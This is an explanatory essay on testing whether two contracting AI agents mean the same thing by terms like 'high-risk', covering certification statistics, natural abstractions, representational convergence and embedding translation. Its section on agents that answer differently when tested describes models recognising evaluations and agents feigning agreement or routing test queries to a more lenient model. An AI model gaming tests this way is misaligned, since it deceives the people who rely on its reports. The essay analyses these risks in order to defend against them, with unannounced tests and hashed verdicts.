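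Neutral verdicts are another weak point, because an event does not count as a contradiction when one agent takes a side and the other is neutral. If B answered "neutral" on the 35 payments it would otherwise call routine, there would be five contradictions in 965 comparisons and an upper bound of 1.1%. Coverage would be 96.5%, far above the 10% floor in the published simulations. But the contract requires B to either flag a payment or let it through, so a test for this contract should count a neutral verdict as whatever B would do in practice.

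### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour terms. Each run had 1,000 events, with 400 available for certification and 600 held back to measure disagreement afterwards. The limit was 5%. To imitate the randomness of real models, the simulation turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

They then trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to moderate content. Each version learned from 150 examples, and the proportions of labels differed between the two so that their policies would differ. The agents could use 120 scenarios for certification, with a limit of 6%. The researchers then measured disagreement on 50 other scenarios.

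| Agents | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms only | Certified terms, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, identical policies | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Simulated, moderate drift | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Simulated, high divergence | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| Language models | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2 |

The results are most encouraging in the moderate case, where certification removed the terms whose meaning had shifted and reduced disagreement to the level that noise alone produces.

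The fall in disagreement from 40.7% to 1.8% at high divergence is less impressive than it looks, mainly because the agents usually had no certified terms to use. The protocol certified none in 95 of the 100 runs, so the 1.8% comes from the other five. Refusing to certify anything is still the right outcome for agents with random policies, and a clear refusal is useful to someone about to sign a contract.

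Identical agents also lost more than a third of their vocabulary. Noise makes them contradict each other about 2% of the time, well within the limit, but a small sample often can't establish this. A term with that rate passes only about 40% of the time with 100 comparisons, compared with about 94% with 400. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that two agents mean different things.

The same applies to the language models, where three contradictions in 120 comparisons are enough to fail a term under the 6% limit, although the observed rate is then only 2.5%. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. "Harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" all failed, so the agents lost most of the words that a moderator would use to justify removing something. The measured improvement is also uncertain. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% rate comes from at most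 two or three contradictions. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on real language models, but these were small and the researchers had deliberately made them differ.

### Recertification and renegotiation

A certificate describes the agents at the time of the test, and either agent may change afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues simulated this over 50 rounds, shifting one agent's use of a term at round 10. When the agents kept their original list of certified terms, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This was still below the 5% limit, so a monitor tracking only the average across terms wouldn't have raised an alarm.

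Recertification means repeating the test for each term at intervals, using recent events. In the simulation, it removed the term that had shifted. Disagreement returned to about 2%, but the average number of certified terms fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

Renegotiation is meant to recover such terms. The agent that has given more decided verdicts on a term counts as more entrenched, and its usage becomes the standard. If the other agent adopts that usage, both take the test again on new events. This raised the number of certified terms to 4.0. Schoenegger's group describes the mechanism as a sketch, and the rule for choosing a standard looks like its weakest part. B screens payments for many customers and would usually have the longer record, so its meaning of "high-risk" would replace that of the retailer paying for the service. The two agents would then agree, but A would have moved away from what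 its own principal meant.

Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a term with a true rate of 5% is retested on 52 new cases after each failure, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The parties should limit the number of attempts or require larger samples for later ones. The ledger helps because it keeps failed tests visible.

### Cases outside the sample

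Random samples contain few rare cases. A type of payment that accounts for one in 1,000 payments has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 52. Even if A and B contradicted each other on every such payment, this would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall contradiction rate. If these payments could empty an account, the parties need to test them separately, with a limit that reflects what a mistake would cost.

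Terms that depend on context raise a similar problem. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of "sensitive", which may mean different things in medicine and in politics. They expect a term to fail if one agent distinguishes the two uses and the other does not, but whether it fails depends on the mix of test cases. If 5% of the test events are political and the agents contradict each other on half of those, the overall contradiction rate is 2.5%, and the term would pass with a large enough sample.

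The sample offers no statistical guarantee for new kinds of case, because the calculation assumes that future events resemble the tested ones. Suppose every payment to a new supplier in the test was also large. A and B would agree on all of them for different reasons, and would start to disagree when small first payments became common. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify the reasoning of a committee of language models along with its verdict. They proved that, for the same formal guarantees, this couldn't certify more decisions than a test of verdicts alone, and they claim no gain in safety.

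The agents may also have more information in live operation than in the test. Both parties and the auditor need access to the same test events, so payment records would probably have to omit confidential details. If B also uses a customer's account history when it screens real payments, its verdicts in the test may not predict its verdicts on those payments.

In larger groups, two agents that each agree closely with a third may agree less closely with each other. If A and B contradict each other on 5% of cases, and B and C on another 5%, then A and C may contradict each other on 10%. Schoenegger and colleagues expect the number of tests to grow with the number of agents. Some of that growth is avoidable, because if ten agents all judge the same public events, a single set of verdicts is enough to compare all 45 pairs.

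### Agents that answer differently when tested

The protocol assumes that agents give the same verdicts during the test as they would in ordinary use. An agent could feign agreement to get a term certified, then apply its own meaning later. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that to do this, the agent would have to recognise the test, anticipate how its answers affect what happens later, keep up the deception across all the events and then switch back. They judge this "likely beyond current architectures".

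The first of these steps was already possible. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, found that the model recognised many safety tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. When a model scored one record of each kind, it had a 76% to 89% chance of rating the test as more test-like, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

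A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but it brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

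None of this shows that models carry out the remaining steps. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues list experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had little effect on the answers of openly available models. These studies also concern safety and general ability, and a model that behaves better when watched may not tend to misreport what it means by a word.

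The estimate of "beyond current architectures" still seems too reassuring, because gaming this protocol doesn't require a model that plans. The test requires a formal verdict on a numbered event, and ordinary software can recognise such a request. B's operator could send those requests to a more generous model than the one that screens real payments. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An agent could also unintentionally produce a misleading result if it is more careful when it recognises a test and therefore flags more payments.

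Schoenegger and colleagues suggest unannounced tests and events kept in reserve. A and B could go further and replace the separate test with the earlier remedy, in which A judges some payments that B considers routine. If a random draw picks the payments after B has flagged them or let them through, B can't tell in advance which ones A will judge. This works only once the service is running, so it can't replace a check before signing.

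A should also commit to its verdicts in advance. If A could wait until a payment turned out to be fraudulent before calling it high-risk, it would look better at spotting risk than it is, and B would look negligent. Each agent should therefore publish a hash of its verdict before it sees the other's answer or the outcome, and reveal the verdict afterwards.

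## Whether separately trained models form the same concepts

Schoenegger's protocol needs separate evidence for every term. This would matter less if learning systems tended to form the same concepts because they all learn from the same world. Two agents could then usually assume that they mean the same thing by a term, as two strangers do with "dog", and test only unusual terms.

### Natural abstraction

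The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Any system much smaller than the world has to summarise it. He expects many different systems to settle on much the same summaries, because distant parts of the world affect each other through only a few variables. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed his work in 2023, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs never affect the mouse in a way it could predict, but the cat's position and direction do. A robot avoiding the same cat would also benefit from tracking these.

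Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they already have most of the concept before they hear the word. They then work out when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose an agent observes X₁ and X₂, the molecules in two well-separated regions of a container of gas. A latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

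- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

For a gas in equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. An agent can estimate it from either region, and once the agent knows it, the exact state of one region reveals almost nothing more about the other. The speed of a single molecule in one region fails the redundancy condition because an agent can't work it out from the other region.

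The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent that meets the mediation condition, but the two latents may otherwise differ greatly. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, each region alone determines it, so it is part of what they have in common and Bob's latent must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain Alice's in both cases only if she could compute hers from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

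The theorem also holds approximately. In a worked example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition. Whether most flips come up heads is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, an agent who knows the bias is uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

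Two agents who both track a coin's bias can still use a word differently. Suppose one calls a coin "heads-heavy" if its bias towards heads is above 50%, and the other only if it is above 60%. Each could easily compute the other's category after learning the rule, but until then they disagree about coins with biases between 50% and 60%. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents, which is hard.

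The assumption that both agents already make the same predictions is also a strong one. The retailer and the payments company hold different data, and there is little reason to expect a model trained to predict fraud to make the same predictions as one trained to predict default. Natural latents don't always exist, either. A supplier's intention to commit fraud might come close to being one, because it can leave traces in many separate invoices. The amount of fraud the retailer will tolerate leaves no trace in the invoices, but it affects where the retailer sets the threshold for "high-risk".

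### Objections to the theory

Two of Chan, Lang and Jenner's main objections to Wentworth's earlier theorems also apply to the 2025 paper. The first is that the theorems concern information but not how hard it is to compute. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original but is useless to someone without the key. If B's model contained A's concept in a similarly scrambled form, a translation would exist but nobody could use it.

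Second, the result depends on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Physicists use both the particles' two positions and their midpoint and separation to describe such a pair. In the first description, one can tell from either position which side the other particle is on, but in the second this redundancy can disappear.

Wentworth accepted the first objection and said he was working on it. He replied to the second that the local structure of the physical world strongly favours some variables, since no sensible agent would combine five distant regions into one variable. The reviewers were not fully convinced, because a midpoint and a distance also look like sensible variables.

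The reviewers also objected that the theorems described infinite distances, while useful concepts work at moderate ones. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing next to it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the 2025 theorems, which allow for approximation, largely address this objection. It is harder for a theorem to address the reviewers' complaint that few direct experiments supported the hypothesis.

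### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes a more empirical approach. It proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives, including image and text networks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

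Huh and colleagues also prove that in an idealised world, certain models would learn the same similarities between events whether they were trained on images or on text. The proof requires every image and every text to capture its event completely. They recognise that real data often doesn't do this, since a picture, for example, can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

To test such a hypothesis, researchers compare embeddings, the lists of numbers by which models represent their inputs. Two models may use lists of different lengths, so the usual measures compare how each model arranges the same inputs relative to each other. Suppose two models each represent six payments by a single number:

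| Payment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each payment's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. With k = 1, the overlap is 100%, because both models pair payment 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. With k = 2, it falls to 50%, which is barely better than the 40% that unrelated models would average (k/(n − 1) for n payments).

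Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. If X and Y hold the two models' embeddings, with one row per payment and each column shifted to average zero, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. With one number per payment, it equals the squared correlation, which is about 0.26 in this example. The two models agree perfectly on which payments form a pair but disagree on how the pairs are arranged.

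Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it placed close together belonged to pictures that a vision model also placed close together.

The highest overlap in this comparison was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. This is still well above chance, which would be about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 pictures. Huh and his co-authors leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap probably comes from information that short captions omit.

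### The dispute over what converges

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can look more similar without being so. First, CKA between unrelated embeddings rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, and larger models' embeddings usually have more dimensions. Neighbour overlap is much less affected. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives them more chances of a high score.

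Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that picture 1 no longer goes with caption 1, and recalculates the highest score many times to show what chance alone can produce. If the real score is 0.50 and the threshold from the shuffled data is 0.40, the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.17. Scores below the threshold become zero.

After calibration, the convergence in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but they did not converge on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other.

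*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In the toy example, each model's tree has five links, and the two trees share three of them (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6), an overlap of 60%.

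By this measure, models did converge globally, even after calibration. When You and colleagues also required the models to agree on distances, the trend weakened at both scales. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenged both studies in October. In the toy example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, so the tree adds no information beyond the 100% neighbour overlap. Shi's group found that links between nearest neighbours make up about 88% of the shared links in the vision and language models it studied. The remaining shared links were more common than chance, but did not clearly increase with model size.

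Shi and colleagues object that the calibration Gröger used can itself remove the global trend. The chance level of the highest score across layers depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses, so the correction can be larger for some models than for others. Among the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a positive trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. LLaMA-1 comes in only four sizes, so a trend within it is weak evidence about models in general, but the example shows that losing a trend after calibration doesn't necessarily mean there was none.

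Gröger et al. were right that raw scores from models of different sizes are not comparable. Whether models converge globally is still open, but there is better evidence that they agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours. This agreement collapses on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours compared stays the same. Shi et al. attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among 100,000 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,000, which makes the comparison finer. This finer comparison is more relevant to a contract, where disputes tend to concern similar payments on either side of a boundary.

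Other critics question what convergence would show. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data align, but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that representations can't literally converge to the underlying reality in Huh's theory, because that reality is a probability distribution over events, not a representation. Landau and Keren argue that their objection to correlation also applies to these similarity measures, and that the hypothesis needs an analysis of how models use their representations in tasks.

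### Untrained models and wrong answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their results include several that the Platonic hypothesis would not predict:

| Comparison | CKA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training | Untrained models: 0.864 | Trained models: 0.612 |
| Stage of processing | Before the decision: 0.875 | After the decision: 0.274 |
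| Difficulty | Problems most models failed: 0.897 | Problems most models solved: 0.830 |
| Answers of the two models | Different: 0.951 | The same: 0.906 |

They argue from the first row that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less alike. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal this, because it tests whether two models are related at all, not whether learning made them similar. Untrained networks with similar designs may well group similarly worded problems together.

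The exact figures may be unreliable because Usama and Chang used uncalibrated CKA on a few hundred problems at a time, with models whose embeddings contain thousands of numbers. Chance inflates the score under these conditions. Their average of 0.612 for trained models also seems inconsistent with the 0.830 and 0.897 they report for trained models on easy and hard problems. But neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), so the direction of the CKA result is more credible than its size. That result is less of a problem for Huh's comparison of vision and language models, which receive different inputs.

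The difficulty result also varies by subject. In mathematics, models were more alike on the problems that most of them solved. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic can be done correctly in only a few ways.

The last row is the most relevant to A and B. If similar representations produced similar verdicts, CKA should have been higher where two models gave the same answer, but it was slightly lower. The difference may not mean much, because the number of problems in each group varied between pairs of models and CKA is sensitive to that number. Still, CKA was 0.951 where models gave different answers, which is a clear reason not to use it to predict agreement.

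### Similar representations and different boundaries

An agent could flag payments by comparing a weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding with a cut-off. CKA and neighbour overlap depend only on the embeddings, not on the weights or the cut-off. Suppose two agents use the first model in the toy example, but one flags payments with a value of at least 5 and the other flags those with a value of at least 10. Both similarity measures equal 1, but the agents disagree about payments 3 and 4. If the second agent instead flagged every payment below 5, the two would disagree about all six, and the measures would still equal 1.

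The agents could also weight features differently. Both models might represent how new a supplier is and how large a payment is identically, while A gives more weight to the first and B to the second. Similar representations would then show that B has the information to apply A's concept, but not that B applies it.

Usama and Chang got a similar result when they trained a probe to predict from one model's internal states whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would be right 62.9% of the time. Removing the information the probe relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of a model's answers, depending on the test, so the models apparently made little use of it.

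Convergence could still make concepts easier to teach. If B's model already places payments near the ones A would consider similar, B might learn A's boundary from a few dozen examples instead of thousands. Similar embedding spaces should also be easier to translate between. But the companies would still have to choose the examples and then test B on other payments, and convergence would not reduce the number of test cases needed to certify a term to a given standard.

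### Models that make the same mistakes

Models' answers are more direct evidence of shared concepts than their embeddings are. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. Researchers therefore look at whether models also agree when both are wrong.

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and architectures. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes became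 more alike as the models became more capable. In their tests, models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

This is better evidence than any CKA score that separately trained models share concepts, because it concerns what the models do. It has other possible explanations, such as errors in shared training data or an especially tempting wrong answer. The tests also had answer keys, which don't exist for "high-risk". But the results make it plausible that A and B would often agree on unfamiliar payments even if different developers had trained their models.

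The agents might then share a concept that neither principal has, even without the common base model that Reid and colleagues warn about. Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts vary, so there may be no single human concept for models to converge on.

Correlated errors also make a second agent less useful as a check. Suppose the retailer's risk officer considers 80 payments high-risk and A misses 20 of them. If B misses a quarter of the 80, independently of A, it should catch about 15 of the 20 that A missed, and comparing the two agents' flags would reveal them. If B misses 15 of the same 20, the comparison reveals only five. A third language model acting as auditor could well miss the same payments.

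Buying the auditor's model from a different developer may help, but the parties shouldn't rely on that or on a low CKA score. Usama and Chang recommend choosing which models to combine by how differently they behave, because differences between models' representations are weak evidence that they make different errors. For A and B, this means asking each risk officer to judge a sample of payments without seeing the agents' verdicts, then choosing an auditor that catches the payments their agents miss.

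## Translating between the internal spaces of different models

If two models arrange the same payments in similar ways, a program may be able to convert one model's embeddings into the other's. A could then locate the payments it classifies as high-risk in B's space. The simplest way to build such a translator uses paired examples, which are items that both models have embedded.

### Fitting a rotation to paired examples

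Suppose each model represents a payment by two numbers:

| Payment | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

The three points form the same triangle in both spaces, even though their coordinates look unrelated. A quarter turn anticlockwise puts A's triangle exactly on top of B's. If A's model places a fourth payment at (1, 1), the same turn gives a predicted position of (−1, 1) in B's space, which the companies can check by running B's model on that payment.

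Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and never match exactly, so a program has to find the best compromise. With X and Y holding the two models' embeddings, as in the formula for CKA, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition allows only rotations and reflections. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ, which leaves out the stretch Σ. In the example, XᵀY has rows (−2, 8) and (−2, 2), so R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the quarter turn.

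A less restricted map would fit the pairs at least as well but preserve less. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sets out which properties each kind of map preserves. Rotations and reflections keep all distances and angles, and uniform scaling still keeps the angles. A general linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so two payments that are neighbours in A's space may end up far apart. Two companies that claim their models have "the same" representation should therefore state which kind of map they allowed.

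Using rotations has some theoretical support. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one family of training methods and under idealised conditions, separately trained models differ only by a rotation.

### Shared anchors and stitched models

In 2022, Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which need no fitted map. Both sides choose the same set of items as anchors and describe everything else by its similarity to them. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks on a map. If E(z) is a model's embedding of item z, and the anchors are a₁ to aₖ, the item's relative representation is

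r(z) = [cos(E(z), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(z), E(aₖ))],

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With the first three payments as anchors, the fourth payment becomes (0.71, 0.71, −0.95) in both spaces, because a rotation doesn't change any cosines. A and B could exchange such lists without revealing their models. The anchors have to be varied enough, though. If none of them is a payment to a new supplier, the lists may not separate new suppliers from old ones.

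Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal states. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map, then measure how well the combination performs. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu, 2026) stitched together pairs of image classifiers with the same design. When the map was a rotation fitted on 1,024 images, the stitched networks correctly classified 97% of handwritten digits, 73% of photographs in a ten-category test and 35% in a hundred-category test.

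Stitching is a more demanding test than CKA or neighbour overlap, because the second network has to produce correct answers from the first one's states. But a flexible enough map could do part of the classification itself, which is another reason to restrict the map to rotations.

### From word vectors to unpaired translation

The first attempts to do without pairs were in translation between languages. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors for different languages had similar geometry, and used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between them. In 2017, Alexis Conneau and colleagues removed the need for the dictionary. Their method uses adversarial training, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones in the target language, and adjusts the map until the discriminator can't tell them apart. It then treats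 the most reliable matches as a dictionary and refines the map with Procrustes.

*Learning Cross-lingual Embeddings from Twitter via Distant Supervision* (2019) describes an alternative method, VecMap, that also learns an orthogonal map but extends its dictionary at every step. *Unsupervised Cross-Modal Alignment of Speech and Text Embedding Spaces* (2018) applies the adversarial method to spoken and written words.

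Anders Søgaard and colleagues showed in 2018 that the adversarial method depends heavily on how similar the two sides are. It worked well for English and Spanish but found almost no correct translations between English and Finnish or Estonian. It also did badly when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text. A weak hint, such as words spelled identically in both languages, helped a good deal. The failure across kinds of text is more worrying for a retailer and a payments company, because they hold different data even if both write in English.

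### How vec2vec works

Word vectors cover a limited vocabulary that largely overlaps between languages. Embeddings of whole passages are harder to match because two collections may have no passages in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for translating between such collections without paired examples.

Each model gets an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a shared latent space, and an output adapter that converts them back. A shared network sits between the adapters. To translate, vec2vec uses the first model's input adapter and the second model's output adapter. Training combines four goals:

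- Adversarial: discriminators should be unable to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, or to tell which model a point in the shared space came from.
- Reconstruction: an embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: an embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged.
- Geometry preservation: the similarities between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

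For one pair of models, removing the geometry goal, the cycle goal, or the discriminators in the shared space reduced correct matches from 91% to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages, drawn from search questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated new texts and checked how often the correct target embedding was the candidate closest to the translation. Each cell below gives the average cosine similarity to the correct embedding, followed by the share of correct matches.

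| Models | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 0.92, 100% | 0.90, 100% | 0.91, 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0.80, 99% | 0.74, 99% | 0.74, 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87, 95% | 0.85, 95% | 0.85, 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83, 84% | 0.80, 53% | 0.82, 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74, 82% | 0.67, 80% | 0.66, 1% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because Stella and GTE both build on the model BERT, and their embeddings matched perfectly on Wikipedia without any translation. Granite and GTR have different origins, and their embeddings matched no better than chance without translation, so their 99% is striking. The tweet test was also easier, with 800 candidates instead of 8,192. Translation into CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, succeeded between 0% and 35% of the time.

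Jha and colleagues regard the results on tweets and medical records as evidence that the translator works on unfamiliar text. The medical record results only partly support this. In translations from GTR to E5, the correct record ranked about 1,414th on average, compared with about 4,096th for guessing, so the translation preserved some information but far too little to identify a record.

### Stability and data needs

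Vec2vec is also slow and unreliable to train. A full run took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. Within a fixed amount of training, 14 of 15 runs on related models reached 80% correct matches, but only 3 of 15 runs on unrelated models did. In another test, translation from GTE to GTR still worked fairly well with 50,000 passages from GTE (81%) but failed with 10,000 (1%).

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces the adversarial training with simpler steps. It groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and matches clusters across models by comparing their similarities to the other clusters in the same model. It then uses the matched clusters as anchors for relative representations, pairs each embedding with the average of its closest counterparts, and fits a rotation with Procrustes. Repeating the matching and fitting improves the result.

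The method runs in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and needs about 26,000 passages from each model. It found the correct match at least 96% of the time for all 20 combinations, including 98% from GTR to E5. One pair of models needed 30 clusters, and even then some runs in one direction reached only about 90%. Dar tested the method only on the Wikipedia data, with both halves drawn from the same source, so the result doesn't show that it would do better than vec2vec on medical records.

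Other work supports using rotations without paired data, with some limits. Narayanaswamy and colleagues rotated one space until its dense regions lined up with the other's, restarted 50 times and kept the best fit. Their stitched image classifiers did almost as well as those with paired data, but they found that word vectors and CLIP often still needed anchors. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) applied mini-vec2vec to brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. A translated scan matched the right one of 515 photographs 78% of the time, compared with 88% for Procrustes with paired data. Because the result depended on the starting clusters, they generated ten maps for each pair of people and chose the ones that agreed best when combined.

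Training may also produce a poor translator. *DuoJEPA* (2026) found that its translator had learned a mapping close to a rotation, but not the best rotation between the two spaces.

In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) question whether one map for the whole space is reliable when the two datasets overlap only partly. In their tests, short distances matched closely across models, but the correlation for long distances fell to nearly zero. Their method therefore compares each item with nearby anchors and combines votes from many small sets of anchors to choose a match. Starting with only 15 pairs, it recovered over 90% of the links between Mistral's and OpenAI's embeddings of one financial dataset.

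### Agents that exchange internal states

With a good enough translator, agents could send each other internal states instead of text. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that agents lose information whenever they put a state into words. Many different states lead to the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the original, and the errors build up over a long exchange.

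The argument shows that text discards information, but the receiver may not need what is lost. B doesn't need A's full internal state to learn that a payment is for 12,000 euros. The argument also treats the sender's and receiver's states as points in one common space, but two different models have no such space until somebody builds a translator, which adds its own errors.

In 2025, Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one language model partway through its computation and combined its activations with another model's. They reported better results with less computation than when the models exchanged text. The same year, Tianyu Fu and colleagues introduced Cache-to-Cache. A language model keeps a cache of numbers about the text it has already read, and their method trains a network to convert one model's cache into a form another can use. They reported somewhat higher accuracy than with text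 and about half the delay. Both teams measured success by performance on tasks, which did not require an outsider to understand the messages.

An auditor can read a text message and judge what it commits each side to. A cache is harder to interpret because it may contain millions of numbers, and their effect depends on the model that receives them. A hash can prove which numbers A sent, but the auditor would need B's model, the translator and the rest of B's input, all in the versions used at the time, to find out how those numbers affected B. Rerunning the exchange would show how B responded, but it wouldn't produce a statement that both agents had accepted.

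Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that natural language supports interpretability and human oversight. Agents within one company could reasonably share internal states where speed matters, but they should have to use text for anything that binds another company.

### What a translator could add to the payment contract

A and B can run their models on the same payments, so they have paired embeddings and don't need unpaired methods. Those methods are more useful to someone who has only one side's embeddings, such as an attacker with a stolen database, which is the case vec2vec addresses.

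A translator fitted on those pairs could suggest correspondences that comparing names would miss. Suppose it maps A's 80 high-risk payments into B's space, where most fall among the payments B labels "critical" and the rest among "elevated" payments to new suppliers. The companies could then test that combination as a definition of A's "high-risk" in B's terms.

It could also carry over A's boundary. In the two-dimensional example, if A flags a payment when its first number is at least 1, the equivalent rule in B's space flags a payment when its second number is at least 1. B could run this rule alongside its own and list the payments for which the two give different results.

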